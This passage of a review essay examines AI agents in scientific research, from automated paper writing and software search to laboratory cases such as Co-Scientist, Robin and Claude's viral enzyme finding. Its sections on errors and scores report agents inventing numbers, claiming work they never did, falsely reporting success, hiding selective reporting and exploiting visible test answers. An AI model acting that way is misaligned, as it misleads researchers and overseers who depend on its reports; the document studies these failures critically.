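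Passing peer review is also weak evidence of quality, whoever wrote the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments in which two committees at a leading conference reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer could also submit dozens of papers and report only those accepted, though Lu and colleagues avoided this by submitting to a single venue and reporting all three results.

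### Writing software to beat a score

Google's system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) has a narrower job. A person supplies a problem, some data and a way to score answers, and ERA writes software that scores as high as possible. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a loop like AlphaEvolve's, in which a language model rewrites a program and a computer scores the new version. ERA then chooses which program to rewrite next by finding the one with the highest value of

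r + (c ÷ n) × √N ÷ (1 + v).

Here r is higher for programs with better scores, n is the number of programs so far, and v counts a program and its descendants. N is the sum of v over all programs, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for programs with few descendants, so ERA returns to less explored branches when the best branch stops improving. Scores typically level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

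ERA did well in every field that Aygün and colleagues tried:

| Field | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Combine data on single cells from different laboratories without losing real biological differences | 40 of 87 methods beat every published method on a public leaderboard, the best of them by 14% |
| Epidemiology | Forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 | 14 models beat the official combined forecast over a three-week test; in a separate test over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error was 26, against 29 |
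| Forecasting in general | Predict 28 data sets from seven domains | A separate program for each data set beat the whole May 2025 leaderboard; a single program for all of them was competitive |
| Satellite images | Label every pixel | Expert level |
| Neuroscience | Predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish | Expert level |
| Numerical analysis | Solve integrals that defeat standard algorithms | Expert level |

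The genomics result is particularly convincing, because ERA developed its methods on one data set and Aygün and colleagues tested them on others, with 1.7 million cells. The COVID-19 comparison is less fair, because the other teams made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while ERA worked afterwards with data downloaded in May 2025, which may have included corrections that the teams didn't have.

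*The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) groups ERA with The AI Scientist as evidence that AI has become an autonomous research agent. That description fits ERA poorly, since people chose every problem and every score. Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish improving a predictive model from making a genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

Making existing software faster is another task with a clear score. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude optimised more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design proteins and other biological molecules in just under four weeks. The models now run about four times as fast on average. An earlier attempt had sped up seven models by up to 2.5 times. Claude also made a low-memory version that can handle systems of more than 10,000 amino acids, nucleotides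 and atoms on a single machine.

The speed-up matters because this work is expensive. In an earlier project to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target, which paid for about 2,500 hours on a high-end chip. If Claude spent all of those hours running models that are now four times as fast, the same work would cost $2,500. But the extra speed doesn't make the models' predictions better, and someone still has to test the proteins. Anthropic is co-sponsoring a competition that includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

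### Errors in papers that agents write

A finished paper can look much the same whether or not its experiments were sound. Independent researchers have therefore checked agents' papers against the underlying code and logs, and the early results were bad. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues of The AI Scientist, in which five of twelve experiments failed and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *MLR-Bench* that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Such results can arise when an experiment fails to run and the agent generates placeholder data, then carries on as if the analysis had worked (*SciIntegrity-Bench*, 2026).

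In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for subtler faults in Agent Laboratory and the open-ended version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to work out whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule.

They first asked each system to pick four of 20 data sets to test its method on. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each one, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list.

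Next they tested for data leakage, in which a program learns from data reserved for testing it. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program without access to the test labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test labels. Some scores were still too high because the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, which the papers didn't always disclose.

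Both systems also reported results selectively, running many experiments and choosing which to write up. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five candidates and left everything else alone, the systems' choices followed the test scores. Choosing this way can exaggerate performance. Suppose 20 programs all have a true accuracy of 70% and each takes a test of 1,000 questions. Chance moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score nearly 73%. A paper that reported only that program would overstate its accuracy by almost 3 points.

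Readers are unlikely to notice such faults from the paper alone. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers classified them correctly 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was correct 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a milder case, ResearchArena, in which an automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR. The papers looked worse once reviewers examined the code and results.

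Those two systems ran on older models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine newer agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents could see these conditions, had the original code and data, and had no time limit.

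None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own logs. Stronger models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published machine-learning papers, also found that the most common failures occurred less often among the strongest agents.

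A single fault was enough for a paper to fail the integrity check. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most successful agent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different run, experiment or measure. These are still serious errors, but software can catch some of them. The researchers wrote a program that traces each number to the run that should have produced it. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, though it could certify only about a quarter of those it checked. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success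 on all eight of its tasks when it had succeeded at none. The false claims stopped once its developer made it pass a separate check before it could report success.

Tracing numbers doesn't catch selective reporting, because every reported number may be real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents' notes showed that they knew they were doing this, but their papers mentioned it only in passing or not at all. After the researchers corrected for this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

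### The cost of experiments in AI research

Even a careful agent can check only what it can afford to run. Anthropic's figures for protein design imply a price of about $4 for an hour on one high-end chip, so an agent could run a thousand one-hour experiments for $4,000. But suppose that testing whether a new training method improves a leading model requires a full training run on 10,000 chips for 60 days. At the same price, that run would use 14.4 million chip-hours and cost about $58 million, and a fair comparison would need a second run with the old method. AI research therefore also has slow, expensive tests, even though it doesn't require lab work.

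Researchers usually test a method on small models and extrapolate. They can often do this because a model's error tends to fall smoothly as they use more computing. As an illustration, let C be the number of chip-hours, and suppose that the error is

4 × C^(−0.05) with the old method and 3.8 × C^(−0.045) with the new one.

In a one-hour experiment, the new method's error is 5% lower than the old method's. But its error falls more slowly as computing increases, so the new method is worse beyond about 28,500 chip-hours, and its error is about 3% higher in the full training run. An agent that ran only one-hour experiments would recommend the wrong method.

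The agent could get some warning by running both methods for 1, 10 and 100 hours, which would cost about $900. The new method's advantage would shrink from 5% to 4% and then to 3%. But random differences between runs could easily hide a change that small, so it would have to repeat each run several times.

Extrapolation can also fail because large models behave differently from small ones. Anthropic's agents had this problem when they studied how weak models can supervise stronger ones. Small experiments let them try many ideas quickly but couldn't show whether the best ones would work on large models.

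### Working without a score

A score makes research easier for an agent because it shows when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions without one. The questions came from researchers who had each spent months on them and written machine-learning papers that were still unpublished. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers then reviewed the papers the agent wrote.

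The human reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses were much like the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

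The agents were therefore fairly good at thinking of hypotheses but bad at deciding when to persist and how much evidence was enough. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in Lee and colleagues' study.

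The lack of a score can't be the whole explanation. In about half of Lee and colleagues' 15 problems, agents had to improve something measurable, such as how quickly a method reconstructs a function, and no agent produced an acceptable paper on those either. An acceptable paper also has to describe the work honestly and completely, which a speed score doesn't measure.

Agents can also cheat to raise a score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study in which a user kept pressing agents to improve their score on a test whose answers the agents could see. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs in which the agent exploited the test, and stronger models did so more often. Telling the agents not to use the answers mostly stopped the cheating, so the problem is manageable if the user foresees it.

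In most of these studies, people still chose the question. The AI Scientist chose its own question within the workshop's theme. *FARS* (2026) describes a system with more freedom, which started with nine topics and wrote 166 papers on 67 topics. But reviewers of a finished paper judge the value of the question and the quality of the work together, so their reviews are weak evidence of how well the system chooses questions.

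ERA allows a cleaner comparison of ideas because every idea in the genomics task was scored automatically in the same way, although people had set the problem. ERA tried 55 methods that each combined two earlier ones, and 29 of them beat every published method. Only five of the 21 new ideas from two of Google's AI research tools did so. The combinations had an advantage, since most of them drew on methods that people had already developed and tested, and the tools date from 2025. But ERA didn't need most ideas to succeed, because it could try all 76 and keep the ones that worked.

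## AI-generated hypotheses tested in biology laboratories

Biologists can rarely test as many ideas as ERA did, so an AI scientist in biology has to produce a short list that includes the right answer. Developers have published several cases in which an AI apparently did this. The best known concern a puzzle about bacteria, drugs for the liver and the eye, and an odd stretch of viral DNA. People did the laboratory work in all of them.

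### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025, Google announced Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). A scientist types in a research goal. One agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another looks for flaws in them. A language model then compares the hypotheses in pairs, simulating a debate about each pair and picking a winner. The system updates their ratings as in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. Other agents combine and rewrite the leading hypotheses, and the new versions go through the same comparisons.

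These ratings depend entirely on the language model's judgement, because no experiment affects them. Google tested them on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. That test doesn't show whether the ratings are reliable for new hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, could offer a harder test because he had an unpublished answer. He and his colleague Tiago Costa study how genes, including those for antibiotic resistance, spread between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, help some of these genes spread. Many phages have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each type of tail usually fits only certain bacteria.

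Penadés and Costa studied cf-PICIs, pieces of parasitic DNA that live inside bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but has to take tails from a phage. They had found the same cf-PICIs in several species of bacteria, which was puzzling if the tails fit only one species. Their experiments showed that infected cells release heads without tails, and that these heads can pick up tails from phages that infect other species.

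They gave Co-Scientist a short description of the puzzle, and within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top hypothesis was that the heads can join with tails from many different phages. Penadés told the BBC he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. He also said the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group had started work on one it had never considered.

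How impressive the match is depends on what Co-Scientist had read. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that its material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group. That paper's title says that these parasites steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the group thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to drop one restriction, which had held the human researchers back, and Le Page suggests that it may simply have missed it. Penadés told him that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces that the system put together.

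Combining published findings can still be valuable, as it was when Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years of work. However, headlines comparing the AI's two days with the group's ten years overlooked the difference in their tasks. The group had spent much of that time discovering the parasites, noticing the puzzle and proving the answer in the laboratory, whereas Co-Scientist started with the puzzle and didn't have to prove anything.

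### Two liver drugs out of three

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up in a damaged liver. Doctors have few drugs for it, so he asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat it. The system suggested three, all of which act on proteins that control which genes are active in a cell, and Peltz picked two others himself. Co-Scientist's suggestions led to new experiments.

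Peltz's laboratory tested five drugs, three chosen by the AI and two by Peltz, on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that the researchers had made fibrotic. Guan, Cui and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) that two of the AI's drugs reduced the fibrosis and neither of Peltz's did. One of the two successful drugs was vorinostat, which American doctors have prescribed for a type of lymphoma since 2006, so its side effects in people are well known.

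This is one of the few cases with a human comparison, but five drugs are too few to show whether the AI or Peltz chooses better. If two of the five were bound to work and the AI and Peltz had divided the drugs at random, both working drugs would have gone to the AI 30% of the time (three of the ten possible pairs). Even if all three of the AI's drugs had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the probability of that result by chance would have been 10%, still above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

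The suggestions were also less original than they may sound. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that all the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic. Vorinostat blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and Niki and colleagues reported in 1999 that another drug that blocks these enzymes stopped rat liver cells from turning into the type that produces scar tissue. A system that searches the literature widely and selects well-supported candidates could still be very useful to a laboratory looking for new uses of old drugs, but this is different from proposing a mechanism that nobody had suspected.

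Success in organoids is also an early step. Selonsertib, another drug for liver fibrosis, looked promising in a small trial but then did no better than a placebo in two large ones with about 1,700 patients in total.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, went further by having AI interpret the experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe its system in *Robin* (2025). The researchers gave Robin a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys the centre of a person's vision. It affects a layer of support cells behind the retina that every day swallow the worn-out tips of light-sensing cells. The work then went as follows:

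1. Robin searched the literature and suggested several mechanisms behind the disease, with ways to study them in a dish. It gave the highest rank to the idea of making the support cells swallow more debris.
2. It proposed drugs that might do this and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. People tested a selection on cells.
3. A data-analysis agent processed the measurements. It repeated the analysis several times, because separate runs could make different choices about the same data. The best drug was Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
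4. Robin suggested measuring which genes the treated cells were using. People ran the experiment, and the agent found more activity in ABCA1, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
5. Robin proposed a second set of drugs. Ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK and which Japanese doctors already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma, did best.

FutureHouse says the project took about two and a half months from first idea to paper. Robin made more of the decisions than Co-Scientist did in the liver study, since it chose the mechanism, planned the experiments and revised its suggestions based on the results. People chose the disease, decided which of the suggested drugs to test, and handled the cells.

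FutureHouse claims only that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of macular degeneration. The general idea of treating macular degeneration by blocking ROCK, the enzyme ripasudil inhibits, was already in the literature. Zandi and colleagues reported in 2015 that blocking one form of the enzyme in mice reduced the abnormal blood vessels typical of the wet form. Robin's contribution was to connect the idea with the dry form through the support cells' uptake of debris.

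Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin as the first AI system to discover and validate a new therapeutic candidate autonomously. "Validate" overstates the evidence, which comes from cells in a dish. To help patients, the drug would have to reach the back of the eye in sufficient amounts, and swallowing more debris would have to slow the loss of sight. The ABCA1 result is also only suggestive, because a gene can become more active without causing the effect. Researchers could test this by disabling the ABCA1 pump and checking whether the drug still works.

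Trials in this disease are difficult even for drugs with much more evidence behind them. American regulators approved pegcetacoplan in 2023 for an advanced stage of the dry form. The drug was tested in two trials of the same design, with 1,258 patients in total. After a year, it had met the main goal in one trial and narrowly missed it in the other.

### A repeat pattern beside a viral enzyme

Anthropic's work began with a search of a huge database rather than with a disease. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), posted on 23 September, introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the technical details in their report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

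The scientists were interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Laboratories use them routinely, such as in tests for RNA viruses, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against phages. Genes that work together in bacteria and phages tend to lie side by side, so biologists look for new systems by examining the genes next to a known one.

Software has done this for years, but it sorts what it finds by features specified in advance. Yoon and colleagues argue that such software misses anything odd that those features don't cover, so experts still have to look through the results, and the databases are growing too fast for them to keep up. The researchers wanted to see whether agents could do some of that review.

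Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the search ran. People gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went along. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they had:

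- collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases
- scored 3,564 families of genes that might be partners of these enzymes
- written 19 reports for people to read.

One of the reports came from a detour in which an agent read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

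The row looks somewhat like a CRISPR array, but only in its layout. In a CRISPR array, short pieces of DNA from past viruses lie between repeats, and RNA copies of those pieces guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. ART lacks the cutting-protein genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work, found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data other researchers had published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the repeats 15 minutes after infection. A phage probably wouldn't make that much useless RNA, so the repeats are likely to have a function, though nobody knows what it is. Yoon and colleagues haven't shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on these RNAs, or that it could be used to edit genes.

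Fairly ordinary experiments can fill these gaps. A biochemist could purify the enzyme, give it the short RNAs and see whether it makes DNA. A microbiologist could delete the repeats from the phage and see whether it still infects bacteria just as well, though phages this large may be difficult to alter. But finding a pattern's function can take much longer than finding the pattern. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats twenty years before experiments confirmed what they were for.

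### How much of the finding was Claude's

Anthropic's post says that Claude discovered the system autonomously, and that the company's scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Other accounts give people more credit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that Amodei credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. It also quotes the technical report, which says that the agents ran the search without people, but that after they had filed their reports, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

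People chose the database and the type of enzyme to search, knowing that reverse transcriptases had often turned out to be interesting, and Claude's agents did the searching. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He said such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them. But nobody had told the agents to look for repeats. Claude seems to have shown the modest scientific taste needed to notice the row of repeats, think it worth a closer look and include it among 19 reports out of thousands of candidates.

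Some biologists object to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the hard part is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

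Other reactions were more positive. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the report before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the finding a major advance because the AI worked mostly on its own, even though the system may turn out to have no use. The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether an unexplained pattern is a discovery or a lead. CRISPR's history suggests that a lead can be very valuable, but that most of the work comes afterwards.

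### The priority dispute

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarises his interview with the *New York Times*, Mestre first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, but it hadn't published any of this.

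The team had, however, told Claude about it, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story. The researchers used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

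Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't demonstrate that it had. Recul reports that Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

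Anthropic and Mestre could both be right about priority, because Anthropic's claim concerns published work and Mestre's concerns unpublished work. ART could be new to the literature even if specialists already knew about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times* that many people in the field know about these systems. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar one. The enzyme itself was already known, as Anthropic acknowledges. Until Mestre publishes his drafts and analyses, outsiders cannot compare the two findings in detail.

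Whether there was a leak is harder to settle. The session transcripts show an agent reading the DNA and reacting to the repeats, and Yoon and colleagues traced this reaction to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes it less likely that Claude was simply reciting something it had read. But earlier exposure could still have made the model more inclined to look beside a particular enzyme, and the signals wouldn't show why it looked there. An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts. Anthropic could also rerun the DNA search with a model it had trained before Mestre's team knew about the repeats. If the older model flagged them too, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the result, although a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

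If there was no leak, Mestre's complaint is good evidence for Claude's judgement, because the agents took less than a day to pick out enzymes that a specialist team had independently decided were worth four years of work. But the complaint also supports the critics who say that flagging a pattern is the quick part, since the specialists were still working on this one four years later.

### The argument against autonomous natural science

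Four months before Anthropic's announcement, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argued in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that claims of this kind go too far. They accept that AI is already a useful collaborator, and they make an exception for mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. But they dispute that agents built on today's language models can do natural science without people. They think the obstacles come from how developers train and deploy these models, so more computing and better tools won't remove them.

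Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte to replace the flammable liquid that carries ions through a battery. It illustrates four problems.

Software can search for the material that conducts ions best, because conductivity is a number. But a battery made with it may fail because the material reacts with the electrodes or because no factory can make it cheaply. Somebody has to decide which obstacle matters most. Bisht and colleagues warn against measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant, a mistake called the McNamara fallacy after the American defence secretary during the Vietnam War.

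Papers rarely mention that a recipe works only with one supplier's chemicals, or that three groups tried a material and gave up, so a model trained on papers rarely learns these things. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on a laboratory's unpublished failures as well as its successes. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new crystals.

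Developers train models to give answers that people like, which can push the models towards consensus views. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers the same tasks in two fields of natural science and found that the models' hypotheses were similar in meaning.

Most benchmarks test a system on a single prediction and leave out the experiment. They don't measure whether the system can pursue an investigation for months and revise its theory when a measurement contradicts it.

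They argue that adding agents to criticise a model's ideas doesn't solve these problems, because the critics can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. They cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%.

The point about choosing problems fits the laboratory cases well, since Penadés, Peltz, FutureHouse and Anthropic's biologists all decided what to work on. Bisht and colleagues also say that people specified Robin's problem, supplied its data and defined success. They are right that people chose the disease, but they slightly understate Robin's role, because the data came from experiments that Robin had proposed.

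Their point about missing knowledge is true of current training data, but the crystal study shows a way around the problem. The failures were recorded in laboratory notebooks, and once the researchers entered them into a dataset, a fairly simple model learned from them. This looks like a problem of collecting data, which would be expensive but wouldn't require a new kind of AI. Some tacit knowledge is never written down, and a system might have to gain it from its own experiments.

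The evidence on whether models produce similar ideas is mixed. In Bao and colleagues' survey, reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Agreement between models is not always a fault, since models that understand the evidence correctly should agree to some extent.

Bisht and colleagues also doubt that a model would recognise an important anomaly. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. He had found quasicrystals, and won a Nobel prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature would probably have dismissed the pattern as an error. Claude did notice an anomaly in the viral DNA, but a strange repeat doesn't contradict any theory, so it was easier to report.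 But most crystallographers also rejected Shechtman's result for years, so an AI that did the same would be no worse than the experts of the time.

Bisht and colleagues recommend training models with scientific simulations as verifiers and giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs that they revise during an investigation. They don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, and developers could make these substantial changes while still using language models. The paper is therefore more convincing as a description of the systems of early 2026 than as evidence of what later ones can't do.

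### Failures that nobody reports

Whatever one thinks of autonomy, a laboratory deciding whether to use an AI scientist would want to know how often its hypotheses turn out to be true. Published cases can't provide that hit rate, because people are much more likely to write about successes. Let h be the true hit rate, a the chance that someone publishes a success, and b the chance that someone publishes a failure. The share of published cases that are successes is then

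ha ÷ (ha + (1 − h)b).

Suppose people publish 90% of successes and 2% of failures. If the AI is right 10% of the time, 83% of the published cases will be successes. If it is right 50% of the time, 98% will be. Three randomly chosen published cases would all be successes 58% of the time with the weaker AI and 94% of the time with the stronger one. So three published successes are only weak evidence that an AI is the stronger one, even though the stronger AI's hit rate is five times as high.

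A striking match is also likely to occur by chance if enough people try. Suppose an expert could think of ten equally plausible answers to a puzzle like Penadés's, and an AI ranked them at random. It would put the right one first 10% of the time. If 20 laboratories each tried it on an unpublished result, there would be an 88% chance of at least one match, and the laboratory that got the match would be the one to publicize it. Co-Scientist is surely better than random, but one match isn't enough to show by how much. Google has let many research groups try the system, but there is no public count of the groups whose unpublished answers it missed.

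The numbers behind the cases in biology are small or missing:

| Case | What people tested | Outcome | Comparison with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, bacteria | The top hypothesis of five, before the AI proposed it | Matched the unpublished result | None |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Three drugs | Two worked in organoids | Two drugs, neither of which worked |
| Robin, macular degeneration | A selection of its suggested drugs, in two rounds | Ripasudil did best in cells | None |
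| Claude, viral DNA | One system from 19 reports | Makes short RNAs; function unknown | None |

The last case comes closest to letting readers calculate a success rate, because the agents filed a known number of reports, 19. If biologists investigated them all and published every result, readers could count how many were worth the time. Readers would also need a definition of success. An enzyme system that makes RNA counts as a success if the aim is to find something active, but not if the aim is to find a gene-editing tool.

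Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry in which developers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before anyone tests it. Medicine adopted something similar for clinical trials. From about 2000, researchers running large American trials on heart disease had to register them and state in advance what they would measure. Kaplan and Irvin found in a 2015 study that 17 of 30 such trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards (8%). Other things also changed, such as the standard treatments that new ones were compared with, but the drop suggests that the earlier published record greatly overstated how often treatments worked.

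Registering AI hypotheses only when a laboratory decides to spend money on them would be more practical than registering all of them, which would soon fill the registry with millions of ideas that nobody intended to test. Each entry would include the AI's stated confidence and the result that would count as success. Developers might resist, since a public record of failures is bad publicity. Funders and journals could require registration, as journals did for clinical trials.

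### Comparing AI with something

A hit rate also means little unless scientists' choices go through the same tests. Only the liver study tested human choices alongside the AI's, and the human choices were just two drugs, both chosen by one person.

Success rates can be higher in protein design, where each test is cheap. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of the proteins that Claude Mythos Preview designed to attach to a target called RBX1 succeeded, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. That difference is far too large to explain by luck, unless the number of designs was tiny. But the entrants had worked earlier, probably with older design software and different budgets, so part of the gap may come from better tools rather than better judgement. A fairer comparison would give people and Claude the same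 software and number of designs, and test all the designs in one batch.

Penadés's test could be turned into a proper experiment for hypotheses about how nature works. Many laboratories have finished results that they haven't yet published. If 100 of them wrote down their questions in advance, gave each question to an AI and to a few specialists from outside the group, and agreed to publish every answer, they could measure how often the AI was right and compare it with the specialists without running any new laboratory tests. Independent judges would have to decide what counts as a match, because a vague hypothesis can seem to fit almost any result. The experiment would still overstate the AI's ability in one way, since scientists would have chosen all the questions and would already know that each has an answer.

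## How far robotic laboratories and better trials can speed up physical tests

People did the laboratory work for Co-Scientist, Robin and Anthropic's agents, so part of each wait was for someone with a pipette. A robotic laboratory gives that work to machines, and in many such laboratories software also chooses the next experiment. Suppose chemists want to find the furnace temperature that gives the purest sample of a new powder. The laboratory repeats four steps:

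1. Software picks a temperature. It has a statistical model that predicts the purity at each temperature, μ, and how uncertain that prediction is, σ. A common rule is to pick the highest value of μ + κσ, where κ sets how much the software explores. If the model predicts 55% ± 5 at 950 °C and 45% ± 20 at 1,100 °C, and κ is 1, the software tries 1,100 °C, because 65 is more than 60.
2. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients and put them in the furnace.
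3. An instrument measures the product.
4. The software adds the result to its model. If 1,100 °C gives a purity of only 20%, the predictions for nearby temperatures fall, and the next choice is probably 950 °C.

### A-Lab and its 41 new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, runs a loop of this kind around the clock to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) presented its first results. The lab tried to make 58 compounds that existed only as computer predictions, and reported success with 41 in 17 days. A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024).

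A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, and software compared each measured pattern with the one expected from the target compound, which turned out to be the weak step. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through every claimed success, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the materials was new.

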